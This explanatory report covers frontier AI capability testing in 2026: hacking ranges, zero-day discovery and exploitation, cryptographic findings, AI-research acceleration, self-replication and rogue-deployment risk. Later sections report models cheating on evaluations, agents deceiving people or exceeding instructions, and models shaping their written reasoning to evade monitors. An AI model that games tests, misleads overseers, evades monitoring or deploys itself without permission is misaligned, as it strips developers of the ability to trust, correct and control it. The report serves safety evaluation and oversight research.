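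AISI's results for The Last Ones roughly fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three. Under the table's assumptions, models with those averages would finish about 22% and 46% of the time, so both did somewhat worse than expected. This could be chance, or a few steps may have been much harder than the rest and stopped many attempts, as happened to Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower. The assumptions are also unrealistic because a model that fails at a step can often try again.

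Researchers had a similar dispute over language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. This was worrying for safety because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

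Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, much as an attack succeeds only if every step does. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few answers.

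Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about whether researchers can predict an ability, and a jump that comes from scoring can still be dangerous. A company may keep its data if an attacker completes 31 of 32 steps, but it loses the data if the attacker completes the last one. The all-or-nothing score is therefore often the one that matters to the company, although an intruder who gets halfway can also do damage. Partial scores are more useful to testers who want a warning. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of The Last Ones, before any model had finished it.

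It is harder to say how much of the jump on Zero Energy came from scoring. AISI counted a run as a success only if the model supplied the correct credential, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could include attacks that almost worked. A different set of simulated attacks suggests that the underlying improvement was large but less abrupt. The security firm Irregular tested both models on whole attacks that required planning and recovery from mistakes. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

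If chained steps alone explain the success in every completed run, the models must have been very reliable at each step. Even a 78% success rate on a 32-step range requires each step to succeed more than 99% of the time. The experiments that AISI saw the Astra models design suggest that these models could also get past obstacles that had stopped earlier models on every attempt. Both explanations could be true. Partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol would help to tell them apart, because repeated failures at the same obstacle would suggest a missing skill, while failures scattered across the attack would suggest unreliability.

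## Tests against real software and the first "Critical" rating

Even a carefully built simulation such as Zero Energy differs from a real network. Testers can partly avoid this problem by having a model attack software that people already use, such as web browsers and phone operating systems. The makers of this software have spent years defending it against real attackers.

### Why testers turned to real software

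Evaluators were also running out of useful exercises. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* notes that puzzles borrowed from hacking competitions were often unrealistic. Models also soon began solving harder tasks. Irregular wrote some tasks meant to require expert security research. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

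Another weakness of exercises built on known flaws is that a model may have read the solution during training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that zero-days avoid this problem, because a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody had found. Testing with zero-days also allows the software's maintainers to fix the flaws the model finds.

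But it is hard to compare models by the flaws they find, because the results depend on the choice of software, the tools and luck. Once a flaw is public, it is also no longer a fair test of whether later models can discover it themselves. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The faulty code may be switched off in normal use, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a set of challenges designed to make tests on real systems comparable. Each challenge combines a real system, a goal and fixed starting conditions. In one, the model starts from an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and must steal a file from the download folder. Irregular does not plant flaws or suggest a route. As in a capture-the-flag exercise, the model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Irregular also leaves markers that reveal partial success,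 such as an installed app with a unique name. If that name appears in the output of a model attacking through the phone's browser, the model has obtained information the browser should not reveal.

Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty from factors such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly other researchers have already searched it. It compares models only on the same version of the challenges and at the same time, because an unknown flaw may become public within a few months.

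These tests can produce a working attack on software that millions of people use, so testers have to contain both the model and its discoveries. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic put each program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies of the model searched the highest-rated files first. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded minor problems.

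Professional security contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the maintainers. Anthropic said it would publish details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw. In the meantime, it published digital fingerprints of some of its unpublished documents, so that readers could later confirm that the documents already existed at that point. The delay protects users, but outsiders must take many of the results on trust for months.

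### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's skill at building exploits was a main reason for restricting access.

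Earlier models could find flaws but could rarely exploit them. Given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, Claude Opus 4.6 built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This suggests that the model could help people who lack the skills to carry out such an attack themselves.

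Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest one Anthropic described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, despite human review and automated testing. However, Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the model failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

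A thousand runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The total number of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. If the remaining reports were equally reliable, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of slightly less serious ones. But Anthropic sent the most serious reports for review first, so the rest may be less reliable.

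Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found. Carlini and colleagues attributed this partly to the time Anthropic spent checking reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. They said the company might eventually have to relax these checks, and promised that it would announce any change in advance.

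The gap between finding and fixing flaws weakens the case that a restricted release gives defenders enough time. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. A delay of that length protects users only from flaws that maintainers fix in that time, and only if users install the fixes. The delay still helped, because a public release in April would have given attackers the same tool when almost none of the flaws had been fixed.

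### From "cannot rule out" to "meets Critical"

According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical because the model could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary results when it said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It spent the next 25 days gathering more evidence.

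Some of that evidence came from automated tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview had taken full control of the engine through 21 of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, though it may have seen some of these flaws in training. OpenAI therefore also tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and it discovered and used two zero-days.

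Other tests showed large gains. Astra worked out how 99.2% of 262 programs operated without their source code, given four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software like the components it uses to isolate untrusted code. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws in this test were zero-days. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges that covers V8, the core of the Linux operating system and many other programs, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

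Most of these tests supply a known flaw or examine one component at a time. In the tests closest to the Critical definition, OpenAI's security experts set Astra against complete, widely used products and let it work alone. The experts could supervise only for safety and to check the results, whereas a human researcher working with an AI model normally suggests where to look and stops it from pursuing dead ends. Astra received a goal, the product's source code and ordinary research tools, and could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself.

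The first product was a web browser. Browsers run a web page's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to protect the rest of the computer. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several zero-days into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

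The second product was an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours Astra found several zero-days and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the machine before using the exploit. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and has not named either product.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

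### Irregular's test

Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

One of Astra's successful attacks ran commands on the server of a widely used database, and it worked even on the latest version. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app change and delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. But neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

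The difficulty ratings are not very reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Seven Elite challenges are too few to establish a limit, since a model that could solve a quarter of such challenges would fail all seven about 13% of the time. The failures are consistent with a real barrier, but they cannot show how far beyond Astra's ability it lies.

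OpenAI's browser result seems to conflict with Irregular's finding about hardened targets. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra took over part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox. The results may differ because of the products tested or the working conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and many copies of itself, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access. If the conditions explain the difference, Irregular's test understated what a well-resourced attacker could achieve.

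### Do the results fit the definition?

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The expert-led tests targeted this condition, and whether Astra met it depends mainly on what counts as "many" and "hardened".

A browser and an operating system are not literally "many" systems, but they can serve as a sample. If Astra could break into only one in five comparable products, it would have had a 4% chance of succeeding on both. Its two successes therefore suggest that it could break into a considerable share of the world's hardened software, which would be many systems. This argument works only if OpenAI chose the targets fairly and reported every result. OpenAI says it ran "several" such evaluations, on software "including" these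 two products, but it gives results only for these two. The zero-days Astra found in other tests make the broader claim more plausible, although many of those targets were less well defended.

"Hardened" could mean that a product has the protections its makers normally ship. The official browser release and the operating system both qualify, so Astra passed on this reading. It could also mean that every available protection is on and that skilled people have already searched the product thoroughly for flaws. On that reading, Irregular's results are evidence that Astra did not pass. The word in the definition is "hardened", not "fully hardened", which favours the first reading, but a reader could reasonably expect OpenAI's highest level to require defeating more than ordinary defences.

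Other words raise smaller doubts. Browsers and operating systems are critical because almost everything else depends on them, but OpenAI reported no attack on the specialised systems that run a hospital or a power station. The experts also intervened in the browser test by telling Astra that it needed to attack the official version, but they gave it no technical help, and the operating-system test involved no such intervention.

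The second condition is that a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The browser attack arguably qualifies if attacking a single product counts as end to end. If the phrase means a complete operation against an organisation, the evidence in September was weaker. Astra had solved nine of Irregular's ten operations at least once, but only in simulation. Zero Energy later came closer, although the models began inside the network and faced no human defenders.

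OpenAI had good evidence that the first condition was met on the looser reading, but not enough on the strictest one. The looser reading suits the threshold's purpose, which is to bring in stronger protections before serious harm occurs. A company that waited until a model had broken into dozens of fully hardened systems would add those protections long after the model became able to do great damage.

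In November OpenAI also gave Critical ratings to GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. Without one, a model that only just meets the definition gets the same rating as a far more dangerous successor.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 AI models also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. None of the three frameworks compared earlier lists this ability as a separate danger. A program's maker can usually fix a flaw in it with an update, but a weak cryptographic method can affect every program that uses it and may have to be replaced in all of them.

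In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One substantially weakened HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering as protection against future quantum computers. The other improved on an existing attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected systems in use.

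In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that the HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it sped up an attack that is still impractical. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts may still need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

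Outsiders have much less information about the discoveries announced in December. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the weaknesses are long-standing and lie in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

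Two rivals reported such findings and the US government acted on them, which is good evidence that the weaknesses are real. It does not show how close anyone is to using them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but also joined two other agencies in saying that AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. These statements are compatible because encrypted data collected now could be read later. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, and replacing the encryption in future will not protect what they already have.

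A model that finds a mathematical weakness nobody can yet use in an attack might not cross any of the three companies' thresholds, even if much of the internet has to change its encryption as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic ability before release, but neither company has specified in its framework what result would require stronger safeguards.

The NSA asked the companies to suspend the research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a passage from July quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Green had argued that this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its older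 methods and could test the new ones.

His argument is strongest for methods such as HAWK, which researchers can reject before anyone depends on them. When encryption is already in use, finding a flaw early helps only if organisations replace the encryption before attackers can exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, while officials in the US and elsewhere have been aiming for 2031.

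## Tests of autonomy and of AI doing AI research

In the hacking tests, people chose the targets and set the models to work. Developers also test for two dangers that could arise without a human attacker. AI could speed up AI research until new models arrive faster than anyone can check them, or a model could keep itself running without its developer's permission.

Faster AI research is a danger because it can lead to still faster research. Researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment, work out why it failed and decide what to try next. A model that does some of this work well helps them build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the work further. Safety work may not keep up. Suppose a company cut the time it needs to produce a new generation of models from ten months to two, which is the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical threshold. A six-month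 safety study would then describe a model three generations old by the time it was finished.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running programs. To start a rogue deployment on its developer's servers, a model would need computing power and a way to start copies of itself. To start one elsewhere, it would also need a copy of its parameters and money to rent machines. The deployment would last only until people found it and managed to shut it down.

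The two dangers overlap because a model that does AI research works with much of what a rogue deployment would need. OpenAI lists both among the risks of GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. A research model could alter test results, introduce weaknesses into research software or mislead researchers about experiments, and this might look like ordinary work. The company would then base the safety measures for its next models on bad research. The model may also have opportunities to obtain passwords or model parameters.

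OpenAI has set thresholds for AI self-improvement, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made a tracked category, but not for self-replication. The framework put autonomous replication and long-range autonomy among its "research categories", for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

### Testing research skill

With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced the five tests it uses to judge whether a model reaches its High level, which is equivalent to giving every researcher an engineering assistant. One of the older tests had become too easy, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

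| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's own experiments | Share solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small, fast program for a calculation on OpenAI's own chips | Speed compared with a reference program, provided the output is correct |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model on one chip | Share of the original training time saved |
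| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open-weight model in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap closed between that model and a version already trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train models for 72 data-science problems, mostly from competitions | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to daily work at OpenAI. Experienced researchers needed hours or days to solve the original problems. In six of the tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging skill to be an early sign of wider research ability, because many debugging tasks require searching through large amounts of information but do not need new infrastructure.

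GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 problems (78.05%). This was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI rated the model below High. The score is imprecise because there are so few problems. If they are typical of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 88%.

The other tests have clear scales but cover small pieces of research. NanoGPT measures the share of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. PostTrainBench Lite measures how much of the gap between a starting model and its instruction-trained version an AI can close. If the starting model gets 20% on a mathematics test and the instruction-trained version gets 60%, an AI that raises the starting model to 50% scores 0.75. An AI that cheats, for example by training on the test's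 answers, scores 0.

OpenAI warns that success at NanoGPT does not show that a model could plan and run the training of a frontier model. In all five tests, someone has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Much of a senior researcher's value lies in choosing problems, which none of the tests measures directly. This omission matters more for the Critical level, which describes a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up, than for the High level, which describes an engineer's help.

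On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, the first of its public models to reach that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. Mowshowitz calls Astra's gain on NanoGPT a huge jump. He thinks the five tests would not give a good picture on their own but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff learn from using the model. He also notes that some scores fell and says OpenAI should want to know why.

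OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model, but a model that speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the company, perhaps months before any customer can use it. OpenAI did take some steps before release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it assessed the model's behaviour and strengthened the isolation of its research environments before letting more staff use the model. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

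### Why writing most of the code is not enough

Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their research thresholds partly by how fast AI is progressing. Testing a single model cannot measure that speed, so the companies' own records are better evidence. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

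Both findings can be true because writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a project, and choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 70% + 3%, or 73%, of its original time, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the speedup would still be about 1.4 times, well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

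AI's share of code is also weak evidence of how much of the thinking it did. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. And when code becomes easier to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write before, such as an extra chart or a one-off tool. These raise AI's share of the code but may do little for research.

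AI may be helping even if the index is steady, by making up for a shortage of easy improvements. Anthropic's July revision excludes this case from its threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration also requires progress well above historical rates, so the October findings are evidence that the company had not reached it.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts may cover different periods, since Google released several models that autumn. Self-improvement could also have been a major factor while the overall rate of progress stayed steady, if other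 sources of progress were weakening. A measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but both are the company's assessments of itself.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions sharply forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If the estimate is right, it undermines any general claim that AI has yet to affect the pace of research, but it doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's report about itself. The forecast also assumes that a partial speed-up will soon lead to full replacement of human researchers, but the parts of research that AI does worst could hold that back.

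Comparing models' scores over time still means relying on the companies' own accounts to explain any change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, and Anthropic's models have recently departed from their earlier trend on it. Mowshowitz thinks this could partly be because Anthropic's resources grew and its priorities changed, letting it catch up with OpenAI. A company that is behind can improve unusually fast by using methods and computing power that its rivals already have. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a doubling in the pace of progress is probably linked to AI, so the company would have to explain the cause of even a clear change in the trend.

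### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure how well models work by themselves on longer and longer tasks. They rest on the same idea as the AI Security Institute's hacking horizons, but most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

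P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

As with the hacking horizons, the figure is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model, which is usually much less. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

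An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do an employee's daily work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, and the people it times are new to the problem. An employee who knows the company's code might finish the same task in a fraction of the time. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

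METR's task suite is now too easy for the best models. METR (2026) expanded it in January from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but the top of the plausible range was still 2.3 times the main estimate. Because models fail few of the tasks, the results also depend more on how METR analyses them. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

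When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

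| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task. The highest value is more than four doublings above the lowest, which is over a year and a half of progress at METR's recent rate. The choice of marking rule therefore affects the result more than the difference between several generations of models.

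METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning was sound for a model that seemed close to its competitors, but it would be much weaker for one that broke the trend, which is the kind of model the threshold is meant to identify. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information.

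### Self-replication

A long time horizon would not by itself let a model spread to other machines. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the skills a model would need to do this. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's parameters, installing the copy on new machines and keeping it running there. It has 20 groups of tasks covering these skills.

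The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and copy parameters protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models was a credible threat. Its trends report of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on self-replication tests at about 60%, compared with 5% in 2023.

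A model that scores 60% on separate tasks may have a much lower chance of spreading, because it would have to succeed at several stages in a row. With four independent stages and a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. As with simulated cyberattacks, though, modest gains at each stage would quickly raise the chance of completing all of them.

Some of the skills needed for self-replication have since improved a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network suggests that simple security would now do little to protect a model's parameters. But the models on that network did not have to earn money, pass identity checks or keep a hidden system running for weeks, which were the harder parts in 2025. Strong hacking results are therefore good evidence about only one part of self-replication.

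### Could models set up a rogue deployment inside a lab?

A model used inside an AI company already has some of the resources it would have to acquire if it ran anywhere else, including computing power and access to internal systems. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR assessed the companies' whole use of AI, rather than a single model before its launch, because a rogue deployment could begin long before then.

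The companies could not veto the public report, but METR made other concessions to get them to take part. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

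METR disclosed all this and stands by its conclusions. The terms probably hid differences between companies more than they changed the overall finding. Because of them, the public cannot use the report to decide which company has the weakest controls.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used test results, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' information about what agents did at work. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding a complex program in another programming language without its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment would need all three once people started looking for it.

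The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the task or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Cheating to pass a test serves a much narrower aim than trying to keep itself running. But an agent might start an unauthorised deployment because it would help with a task, so the lack of known power-seeking is only partly reassuring.

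When METR later examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably detect worse tendencies too. For the same reason, METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A determined insider could defeat some of it, as a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic showed by testing its monitoring. METR thought it would be very hard for models of the time to do this, because they had to reason in writing to solve difficult problems and the companies could read that reasoning.

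METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR did not report that any such deployment had happened. A small, short-lived one might do little damage, but it would show that the company could no longer reliably stop its models from running things without permission.

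The assessment describes models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning has since become less dependable. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control what appeared in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes escaped detection when testers told it to try. However, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, though OpenAI's monitors could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape when they checked the model's actions as well as its reasoning. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

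## What can make a capability test misleading

METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or at more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Every capability test involves decisions like this, though few results depend so heavily on one of them. Some decisions make a model look weaker than it is, and a company that trusts the result may release the model with too little protection. Others make it look stronger, which can lead to needless restrictions and a false picture of progress. A test can also become less informative over time, until neither a high score nor a low one is good evidence of what a model can do.

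### Scores that are too low

A model can fail a test even when it has the skill being tested. In October 2025, AISI described a review of 6,390 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what models did in its tests. The problems it found included refusals and faults in the use of tools. If a run ends because a command malfunctions, it is scored as a failure whether or not the model has the skill.

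Testers can repair the fault and run the task again, use a helpful-only model, or ask the developer to switch off its filters. For some of its hacking tests, AISI has run models without the filters and also given them internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. But a model with internet access can look up answers, so the test may overstate the model's own skill. The model can also do damage outside the test. OpenAI kept the model offline for ExploitGym, partly to prevent cheating, but this may understate what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do.

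A test can also underestimate a model by limiting how much computing it may use. Testers cap the number of tokens, steps or hours to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 this seldom mattered, because models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck long before they reached the cap. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve about 8% more of AISI's full set of tasks.

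Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost twice as much as the one before. Single runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60 at the 50-million limit, but running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 for one model.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones most like a real attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

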